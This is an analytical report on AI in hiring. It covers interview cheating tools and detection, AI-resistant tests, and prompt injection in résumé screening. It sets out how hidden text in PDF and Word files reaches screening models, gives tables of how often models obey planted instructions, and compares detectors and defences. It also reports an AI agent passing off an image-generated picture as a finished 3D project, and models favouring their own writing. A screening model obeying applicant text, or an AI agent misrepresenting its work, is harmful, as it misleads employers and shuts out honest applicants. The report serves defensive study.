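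Employers also became more sceptical of letters written without the platform's tool. The link between these letters and callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of the 36% drop may reflect the use of ChatGPT, which the platform couldn't track, but workers who wrote every word themselves probably lost out too. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch reacted most strongly.

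Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This does not refute the simulation, which concerns who gets the work more than how many people do. The study also covers only five months after the launch, and employers could still turn to workers' reputation scores, whose link to callbacks grew by 22%.

### Whether a work history is harder to fake

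Freelancer.com calculates a worker's reputation from past jobs and reviews, so workers can't change it directly. In Galdin and Silbert's data, reputation still predicted five-star work after ChatGPT's release, and the drop in its predictive power was within the margin of error.

A chatbot can invent the work history on an ordinary résumé as easily as it writes a cover letter. The history becomes hard to fake only if the employer contacts the places it names. Even a true history may belong to somebody else, as it did with the man The Markup interviewed. The record on a platform account may also be someone else's, since several people can share one account.

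Data from Upwork, a competing freelance platform, cast some doubt on whether employers will keep turning to work histories. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

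The two results may be compatible. Siddiq and Zhang's figure combines ratings with profile text, so it could mask a rise in the importance of ratings. Their data also extend two and a half years later, to March 2026. Clients may have relied more on ratings at first, then decided that a cheap freelancer with AI help was good enough.

Relying on track records is hardest on people who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the platform, up from 71% before. Cui and colleagues warn that losing the cover letter could do more harm to first-time job seekers, who have no reviews to offer instead.

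### AI help during tests and interviews

An employer who no longer trusts the application can test the applicant, but the applicant can use AI there too. Some programs listen to an interviewer's questions and show answers on a part of the applicant's screen that screen-sharing doesn't capture. Others read a coding problem from the screen and solve it. An applicant can also leave a chatbot listening on a phone beside the computer.

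*State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) classifies 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews as cheaters, a figure SHRM has repeated. The analysis comes from Fabric, a company that sells AI-run interviews with built-in cheating detection, and all the interviews took place on its platform between July 2025 and January 2026. According to the paper, Fabric's software combines more than 20 signs, such as response times and language patterns, into a probability of cheating, and the analysis counts anyone above 40% as a cheater. If those probabilities are accurate, some of the people counted as cheaters were more likely to be honest than to be cheating.

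Vijayvergiya says that Fabric detects 85% of cheating, but doesn't give its false rejection rate (the share of honest candidates it flags). Without that rate, the share of candidates who cheated could be almost anything up to about 45%. If *p* is the share who cheated and *f* is the false rejection rate, then the share flagged is 0.85*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = 0.385. If the software flags no honest candidates, *p* is 45%. If it flags one in five of them, *p* is 28%. If it flags three in ten, *p* is 15%, and most of the people flagged are innocent.

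False alarms on that scale are plausible. One of the signs is a steady delay of a few seconds before every answer, which a careful person speaking a second language might also show. Another is eye movement that looks like reading, but an honest candidate may be reading notes. The article is also inconsistent, listing gaze tracking among the signals but stating in its FAQ that Fabric does not rely on gaze detection.

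Fabric flagged 48% of technical candidates and 12% of sales candidates for suspected cheating. The difference is believable because technical questions more often have a single right answer that a model can supply. About 61% of flagged candidates scored well enough to pass the interview. Vijayvergiya takes this as proof that cheating works, but the result would be the same if the software mistook fluent, well-prepared answers for cheating. SocialTalent's *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells* recommends treating the figures as a vendor's account of its own blind spot.

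CodeSignal, which sells supervised online skills tests, flagged 35% of them for possible cheating in 2025, up from 16% in 2024, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). CodeSignal reports that 35% of the flagged tests involved frequent glances away from the screen and 23% involved unusually smooth typing, with few pauses or corrections. These too are suspected cases, not confirmed ones. Two companies with different methods both saw large increases in 2025, so cheating probably rose, but neither company's figures show how common it is.

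### Interviews run by AI

Live AI help can undermine interviews by humans as well as by AI, so it isn't by itself a reason to avoid AI interviews. AI interviewers have done well with ordinary applicants in the largest experiment so far.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The company had received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that were assigned directly to a human or the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. Every applicant then took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters reviewed the interview and the test and made every hiring decision.

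Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by AI, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to last a month. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

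The AI interviews covered more of the required topics than human interviews did, and transcripts suggest that they drew out more of the information recruiters use to decide. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI and 6% of those interviewed by a person. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person.

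About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical faults. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Refusal may be more common elsewhere. In a Greenhouse survey, 38% of job seekers said they had abandoned an application because it included an AI interview. But that figure covers a person's whole job search rather than a single interview, and 70% of candidates said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that they would face an AI, whereas the agent in the experiment identified itself at the start.

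Jabarian and Henkel did not test what happens when applicants have AI help. When an AI conducted the interview, their recruiters gave it less weight and the language test more. If applicants could also get help with that test, the recruiters would be relying on weaker evidence. Lasting a month in the job is also a weak test, since AARP's source thought an impostor could last until about day 90. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

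These results may not carry over to jobs that need more specialised skills. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that candidates in a fluent conversation can be rewarded for a communication style unrelated to the job, but communication is a large part of customer service work.

### Redesigning the test

Employers disagree about whether to forbid AI in tests. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that most recruiters dislike its use in ordinary interviews, but that technology companies are divided over allowing it in coding tests. A ban is hard to enforce remotely, so it may mainly disadvantage the applicants who obey it. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* sets a rule for each stage. Applicants may use Claude to improve a résumé and prepare for interviews, but not in live interviews or take-home tests unless Anthropic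 permits it.

Anthropic makes an exception when hiring engineers to make its software run faster. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test that has allowed AI from the beginning, in which applicants speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and Hume says the company used it to find several of its best engineers among recent graduates with little on their résumés.

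Each new model made the test less useful. By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume changed the problem to start where that model began to struggle and cut the limit to two hours. Some months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and, within two hours, matched the best human result, which came from someone who had also used AI heavily.

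Hume considered requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone, but people typically spend half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, so an applicant's best strategy might have been to watch the model work. The third version of the test uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions that the model was unlikely to have seen before. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume tried.

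The new test resembles the job less than the old one did. Hume says early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but gives no figures, and a correlation with past work doesn't show that the test predicts future performance. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the puzzles may already need replacing. Few employers have an expert who can keep rebuilding a test, or early access to the next model to check the test against.

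Asking applicants to explain their own work is much cheaper. An interviewer can ask why they chose one approach, or what they would change if the client wanted something different. Vijayvergiya suggests asking for a specific example of failure, or asking about a technology that doesn't exist, since a model may make up an answer where an honest candidate would admit ignorance. The article doesn't measure how well this works. An AI assistant used during the interview can also answer follow-up questions, so the method is better for checking whether someone understands a finished piece of work than for proving that they are answering unaided. It also favours people who are good at talking about their work, who may not be the best at doing it.

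Another option is a supervised work sample, in which the applicant does a typical task on the employer's equipment while somebody watches. This makes hidden AI help much harder, but it takes staff time and requires remote applicants to travel. It also measures what the person can do without AI, which may not be what the job requires. Hume counts not being watched as an advantage of take-home tests, because engineers don't normally work under observation. Many of the tasks engineers now spend their time on, such as difficult debugging and checking that a system is correct, are also hard to fit into a short test.

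A paid trial most closely resembles the job. The Freelancer.com results give trials some support, because a reputation there is a record of short paid jobs and still predicted how the next one would go. Cost limits trials to finalists. Two days at $50 an hour comes to $800 per person, which is $4,000 for five finalists but more than $200,000 for 254 applicants, the average for a vacancy on Greenhouse's platform. Applicants who already have a job may be unable to take part. A remote trial also shows only what applicants can deliver with whatever help they have, from software or another person.

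### When AI can do the work itself

If AI can complete the trial alone, good work no longer shows that the applicant is able. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a rough idea of how often this is possible. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The average project is therefore about 25 hours and $580, roughly the size of a generous paid trial. Human judges compare the AI's result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's is at least as good.

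The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives scores of 41.3% for that model and between about 18% and 21% for the other models in its table.

Suppose half of an employer's finalists can do the work, and 90% of those deliver an acceptable project in a paid trial. The other half give the project to AI and submit whatever it produces. If AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, a finalist who passes has a 97% chance of being capable. That chance falls to 85% if AI succeeds 15.8% of the time, and to 69% if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. If AI succeeded 90% of the time, the chance would be 50%, the same as before the trial.

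An employer can improve these odds by choosing tasks that AI does badly, but a longer task won't necessarily help. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people more time. Hume expected longer problems to be harder for AI, and the Center agrees that they are in some fields, such as coding.

Using AI to mark the trial could make matters worse. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models, but it then overestimated two newer models by a factor of two to three. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this. An employer who lets software mark trial projects could miss the same kind of flaw, and would tend to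 overrate the applicants who had contributed least.

A high score on the index doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas an employee also has to interpret vague requests and deal with colleagues. An impostor who depends on AI can pass a self-contained trial and later struggle with those parts of the job.

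Employers could instead test whether applicants can judge AI's work. They might give finalists the bathroom picture and the 3D file and ask whether the project is ready to send to the client. The automated judge's errors suggest that models are still poor at this kind of checking, although employers would need new examples as models improve.

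## Defending a screening model against manipulated résumés

The screening model largely determines who reaches a test or an interview, so some applicants try to influence it by adding text to their résumés that a recruiter would not see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) traces press reports of this trick back to 2023.

### From a file to a score

Software must turn a résumé file into text before a screening model can judge it. The file, usually a PDF or Word document, holds instructions for drawing a page, and a program called an extractor collects the words. Other software then sorts the words into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. Finally, a program compares the fields with the job's requirements, or a language model scores the résumé from the text or the fields.

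A recruiter sees a PDF résumé as displayed, but the screening model receives text extracted from the file, and the two can differ. The PDF format keeps display and extraction separate for legitimate reasons, such as making a document searchable or reading it aloud to a blind person. Liu and Ming (2026) tested seven commercial AI services in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* and found that all seven could receive text that differed from the visible page.

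A screening model can also receive different text from what a recruiter sees when a résumé is a Word document. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten common tools for extracting content from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In 19 kinds of location within the files, at least one extractor read content that people can't see, and in 12, at least one skipped content that people can see. An honest applicant could therefore lose credit for a real qualification that the extractor skipped.

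Cost is a major reason to use extractors anyway. According to Li, extracting the text costs roughly a hundredth as much as having a model read pictures of the pages.

### Hidden instructions and hidden qualifications

Prompt injection means placing text in a document to influence the language model that reads it. In a résumé, the text may be a hidden instruction to rate the applicant highly, for example. It may also be a hidden qualification, which adds a claim about the applicant, such as a skill, a job or a certificate. Some applicants copy the advert's list of requirements.

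A hidden instruction works only if a language model processes it and follows it as if it came from the employer. If software sorts the résumé into fields first, it will probably discard the instruction because it is neither a job nor a skill. A skill listed in hidden text goes into the skills field and raises the score, even in an old keyword-matching program with no language model. This may be why most applicants who hide text add qualifications rather than instructions.

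### How many résumés contain hidden text

The best measurement comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a study of 196,682 real résumés held by hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Of these, 83,277 from July 2024 to November 2025 came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to vacancies. The other 113,405, from July 2019 to December 2025, came from several employers' application databases.

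The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Hidden qualifications made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the product dataset and 95.7% in the longer-running one. Lists of skills were the most common type.

In the longer-running dataset, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The earliest cases predate ChatGPT, so those applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. In the product dataset the share also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés grew because total résumés grew faster than the share fell. The researchers suspect that publicity encouraged the practice in 2024 and that fear of being caught discouraged it afterward, but they did not test either explanation.

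The researchers call their estimate that 1% of résumés contain hidden text a lower bound, because their software must miss some cases. It also raises false alarms, and removing those brings the figure down to about 0.9%. The number of missed cases is harder to estimate. The researchers inspected 100 résumés that both of their detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But if 3% of the passed résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The true share could therefore be several times higher than 1%. All the résumés came through one company, which uses the detectors in its own products.

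### How the two detectors work

The cheaper detector starts with layout rules. For each piece of text, it measures the size of the letters, how closely their colour matches the background, and how much visible ink they leave when the page is drawn. It passes any résumé with no suspicious text. About 2% of résumés go to a language model, which reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident of layout.

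The more expensive detector renders each page as an image and gives the images and the extracted text to a model that can read both. The model lists any text missing from the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose.

| | Layout rules, then a model | Page image compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged résumés that really are manipulated) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
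| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Total for 254 applicants, one after another | About 6 minutes and 3 cents | About 1 hour 45 minutes and $3.40 |

The precision figures are based on manual checks. Both detectors flagged the same 517 résumés, and all 100 that the researchers inspected were manipulated. The layout detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 sampled were manipulated. Extrapolating from these samples gives the layout detector a precision of (517 + 0.6 × 276) / 793, or 86.1%. The image detector alone flagged 85, of which 41 were manipulated, so its precision is (517 + 41) / 602, or 92.7%.

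An employer who rejected everyone flagged by the layout detector would be wrong about one time in seven. That detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion tools. The image detector's false alarms often came from the model labeling visible text as hidden. The image detector also timed out on many long résumés, which is the main reason only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the product dataset received a result from both detectors.

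For a single vacancy, $3.40 is a trivial expense, so the difference in cost matters mainly to a platform that handles millions of applications.

### Why general-purpose detectors fail

Several existing tools scan any kind of text for prompt injection. The hireEZ study tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard caught five of the 100 and PromptArmor caught seven. DataSentinel caught 87, but its precision was only 0.9% because it also flagged more than nine-tenths of the honest résumés.

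The test can't show how much better hireEZ's own detectors are, because both detectors had already caught all 100 of the manipulated résumés it used. But it does show why reading the text alone is not enough, since a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one once an extractor has turned the file into plain text.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) found a similar problem with hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 PDFs, including pairs in which one file contained a hidden instruction and the other a harmless change. PromptGuard missed most of the manipulated files when given only the text. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure scored the manipulated file higher in all 973 test pairs. The researchers warn that real files may be harder than these artificial ones. A simple text-only model also scored perfectly, apparently by learning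 quirks in how the files were made, so near-perfect scores on artificial documents deserve some suspicion.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the text for suspicious phrases. It then checks whether those phrases are visible by running optical character recognition, which reads letters from a picture, on that part of the page. PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 65 real CVs that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, or 0.09%. But Murray had found those CVs by searching the web for similar phrases. A hidden list of ordinary skills contains no suspicious phrase, so PhantomLint would probably never check whether it was visible, and would miss most of the manipulation in hireEZ's data.

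### Whether hidden text gets anyone an interview

The 1% figure counts attempts. HireEZ's data did not include who was invited to an interview, and the researchers chose not to test manipulated résumés on live hiring systems. Two laboratory experiments measured how such résumés affected language models, but without the parsing and filtering software a real employer might use.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, asked nine models to rate 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of hidden text to each profile and counted how often the rating rose. The table shows the results for five of the models without a defence, with GPT-5 mini tested at two levels of reasoning.

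| Model | Instruction to approve | Invented experience | Keywords | False claim that the job's requirements had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
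| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |

Giving GPT-5 mini more time to reason made it much harder to fool. An employer who chooses the fastest and cheapest setting to get through hundreds of résumés may therefore be choosing the most vulnerable one. Some of the smaller percentages may be partly due to chance, since a model can rate the same résumé differently on two readings. All these models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

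The models disagreed widely even about honest candidates. On the same 463 pairings, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. Three people with hiring experience did little better, giving the same yes-or-no answer on only 25 of 61 pairings. For an ordinary applicant, the employer's choice of model may matter more than any text a rival hides in a résumé. But hidden text did help clearly unsuitable candidates. On the 19 pairings that all three people put in the lowest category, the models rated 5% as at least a potential match without hidden text and 42% with it.

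Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, studied rankings instead of ratings. They had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job, some with an added sentence of praise or a direct command. When the candidates were equally experienced and only one résumé contained such text, DeepSeek moved that résumé up by about four places on average with either wording. GPT-4o-mini moved it up by an average of 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for a command.

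When half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, a command in one of the weaker résumés raised it by 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, and with DeepSeek and equally experienced candidates, it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. At hireEZ's rate of 1%, an average vacancy with 254 applicants would have two or three with hidden text, so anyone who tries this would compete with very few others doing the same.

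### Four defences

An employer can add a defence at each stage of screening, starting with how the software reads the file.

Reading the page as an image removes most of the problem, because the model receives only what a recruiter would see. The employer also doesn't have to judge whether an applicant hid the text deliberately or a résumé template left it there. Employers should test this with both short and long files, because Liu and Ming found one service that resisted hidden text in short PDFs but appeared to switch back to text extraction for longer ones. Employers can also keep extracting text but discard whatever the page doesn't display, which takes less computation. Li built a tool that does this for Office files in about half a millisecond per document, with a slower check for difficult cases.

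An image can still contain a visible instruction, so the system must also separate the employer's instructions from the applicant's data. It should take the job's requirements only from the employer's own records and tell the model that nothing in a résumé can change them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this approach on four recent models that anyone can download. They warned each model that the résumé was untrusted and, in one version, replaced every space in it with a symbol to mark the applicant's words throughout. At best, such measures cut the rate at which models followed instructions in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. A warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow instructions in the marked text.

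The source of an instruction matters inside the company too. Without explicit rules, the models obeyed 65% of requests from unauthorized staff to waive a mandatory requirement. Rules and marking cut this to about 1%. Even so, the hiring software should check each user's permissions instead of relying on the model.

Telling a model to look out for cheats can do more harm than good. Mu and colleagues added a rule to reject anyone trying to cheat, and separately trained a model to recognise instructions that did not belong in the text. Together, these defences cut the average success rate of manipulation from 42% to 16%, but they also cut the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46% to 27%. If 1,000 people applied and ten of them hid text, the defences would stop two or three of the ten from improving their rating, but the model would accept about 190 fewer honest applicants.

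*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends using a separate model call to read each résumé and reduce it to fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree. Another program then ranks the applicants using only those fields. A field that accepts only a number can't contain a command, and because each résumé is read separately, it can't lower another applicant's score. Applicants can still raise their own scores by getting a false number into a field.

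The ranking program should therefore score only verified fields. At this stage, verification usually means matching each entry to words on the visible page, because outside checks on 254 people would cost too much. The employer should also decide in advance what happens when a required qualification is missing, because models often overlook such gaps. When Roy and colleagues had models mark each qualification as present or absent, the models detected missing required qualifications between 26% and 87% of the time. Yes-or-no decisions could be even less sensitive to these gaps. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist it for only two of 14 jobs, although the numerical score it gave the résumé fell for all 14.

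Finally, a person should audit the rankings by hand, checking everyone near the top of the list, where successful manipulation would put an applicant. This is more efficient than checking at random, because if 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a random sample of 100 will include none of them more than a third of the time. A random sample of rejected applicants is still useful for finding honest people whom the software has misjudged.

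The auditor should read the original file and judge it before looking at the model's score or explanation. In all 93 cases where an attempted manipulation reversed a decision in Roy and colleagues' tests, the model's stated reasons also contained new errors or contradictions. It also helps to rerun the ranking with the résumés in a different order. When the four models compared two résumés, they favoured whichever came second, and two of them picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

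### The visible lie

None of these defences catches an openly stated lie. If an applicant with two years of experience writes "ten years" in ordinary black type, the claim appears in the page image, contains no instruction, fits the right field and looks normal to an auditor. A chatbot can invent a whole work history this way, and the screening model may prefer its writing style if the two models are similar.

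Applicants who hide a list of skills could evade hidden-text detectors by making the list visible. Doing so carries some risk, since an interviewer could then see the list and ask about it.

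## Whether screening tools and application tools escalate against each other

Royle reports that Daniel Chait of Greenhouse calls the current state of hiring an "AI doom loop". Employers use AI to get through large numbers of applications, and the job seekers they overlook use AI to apply for even more jobs.

Employers and applicants are in an arms race only if each side's use of AI drives up the other's and the extra effort leaves employers no better at picking capable, honest people. Rising use on both sides doesn't prove this, since both could be adopting AI simply because it has become cheap.

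### How people respond to a known rule

Computer scientists call the underlying problem strategic classification, in which people change what a classifier sees once they know its rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

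Applied to hiring, their model is a game with two moves. The employer first announces a rule *f* that accepts or rejects every possible application. An applicant with true features *x* can then present different features *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected presents the cheapest acceptable *y* if it costs less than 2. The employer wants the rule whose decisions, after these changes, most often match the correct decision about *x*.

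The best screening rule often accounts for some gaming. Suppose software shortlists résumés that score at least 70, which separates qualified from unqualified applicants when nobody games the score. If AI rewriting lets anyone add up to 10 points almost for free, but adding more requires something expensive, such as a real certificate, people who deserve a 60 then get through. If the employer raises the bar to 80, only people who deserve at least 70 can reach it, and the shortlist is accurate again. Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal rule when the cost of changing a résumé is the price of the final version minus the price of the original. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation can be intractable.

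Under the higher bar, a qualified applicant who deserves a 75 and writes the résumé unaided now fails. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter rules of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) considers people with unequal means of adapting. If only half the applicants in the example have the AI tool, no single bar separates the qualified from the unqualified. A bar of 70 admits unqualified people who have the tool, and a bar of 80 rejects qualified people who don't.

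When changing a résumé takes almost no effort, raising the screening threshold stops working, because anyone can produce whatever résumé the rule accepts. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, it may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Someone who sends thousands of applications has many decisions to learn from.

However, applicants who adapt to a rule are sometimes improving rather than gaming it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two by whether the change causes a better outcome. If an employer rewards knowledge of a programming language, applicants who learn it become better at the job. Those who only add its name to their résumés raise their scores without improving their work.

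### The price of one more application

Sending one more application is worthwhile as long as *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that it leads to the job, *V* is what the job is worth to the applicant, and *c* is the cost of applying. An impostor might collect $20,000, about ten weeks' pay at $100,000 a year, before anyone noticed. If *V* is that amount and an application costs $0.10, screening deters the impostor only when *p* falls below 1 in 200,000.

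Ten cents per application may be too high an estimate. Chait says Greenhouse's platform has 175,000 live jobs, so a $20 tool that applied to all of them would cost about a hundredth of a cent per application.

Real odds are far better than 1 in 200,000. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) analyses 109 million applications handled by the recruiting-software company Ashby and finds 291 applications per hire in early 2026. An average application therefore had a 1 in 291 chance of leading to a hire and, at the same *V*, was worth about $69. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) gives 194 applications per hire for the United States, with averages between 169 and 474 depending on company size.

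Suppose the employer adds a step that costs the applicant $50, such as an hour or two of unpaid work. Applying stops being worthwhile when *p* is below 1 in 400. This would deter a mass applicant whose chances were ten times worse than Ashby's average, because each application would be worth only $7. It would also deter the average applicant to the smallest companies in Greenhouse's data, where an application is worth about $42. If every employer added such a step and the odds stayed at 1 in 291, an honest person would spend about $14,500 worth of time and effort per job offer. The odds would improve as other people dropped out, but some of them would be honest applicants with little free time.

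Like a cover letter, a written exercise that AI can complete for a few cents would discourage honest applicants more than automated ones.

Employers also worsen applicants' odds by posting "ghost jobs", which they aren't actively trying to fill. These make up between 18% and 22% of posted jobs in a typical quarter, according to Greenhouse data in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). If a fifth of posted jobs are ghost jobs, applicants have to send 25% more applications to reach the same number of real openings.

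### Models that prefer their own writing

Good writers may also feel pressure to use AI, because screening models tend to choose text they generated over text people wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

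Xu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picks its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The three models compared with human judges also chose their own summaries in cases where the judges thought the human version was better. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

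To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues ran simulations for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates in two versions, one with the human summary and one with the evaluator's, and the model chose four of the ten. The versions with the evaluator's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

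The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, the model and two much smaller ones that showed little self-preference decided by majority vote.

| Model | Preference without a remedy | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
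| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Much of the improvement from the vote could come from adding noise. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve the preference, cutting GPT-4o's from 82% to 41%, because the coins would sometimes outvote it. An employer who tries such a vote should also check that the panel still recognises good candidates.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and chose from the summaries alone. A larger, newer experiment suggests the effect is smaller when the evaluator sees the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, in 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favoured model's letters gained an average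 of 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points.

In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small model that runs on a laptop and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates missed the top 25 even when everyone used the same model, and the difference in models pushed out about 1.8 more, roughly doubling the error. Pagan and colleagues worry that this penalises people who can't pay for a better model, although many of those people would probably use a free online chatbot instead of running a model on a laptop.

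Measurable features of style explained most of the preference. The evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advert far more than anything else, so applicants have a reason to keep using AI to tailor their letters even when tailoring no longer shows effort.

### Rewriting every résumé

An employer could remove much of this advantage by giving every applicant the same help. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer rewrite each résumé with its own model, score both versions, and keep the higher score.

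In their model, a résumé has fundamental features, such as skills and experience, and style features, such as vocabulary and organisation. An AI rewrite keeps the fundamentals and replaces the style with a random draw that depends on the AI, not on the applicant. Applicants don't need to know the employer's rule, because rewriting is free and they can submit whichever version is better. Two groups are equally qualified, but one has a better AI. The employer can't tell which AI an applicant used, and sets its threshold to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones.

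Suppose some qualified applicants have résumés that would fail an employer's screen. If a premium model rewrites the résumés, 60% of these applicants pass, compared with 20% if a weak model does, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the employer then does its own rewrite, and this gets half of the remaining applicants through, the pass rates rise to 80% and 60%. The gap falls to 20 points, so applicants have less reason to pay for a better writing tool.

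Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the employer keeps the same acceptance threshold, the scheme never widens the gap between the two groups and never lowers the share of qualified people accepted from either. The employer can keep the same threshold if its model is no better than the best one applicants use, since a stronger model might raise unqualified people above it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that repeating the rewrite many times makes the outcome independent of the applicant's AI, but only if the employer's model is at least as good as the applicants' best. An employer who wants both guarantees has to match the applicants' best model closely, and keep doing so as models improve.

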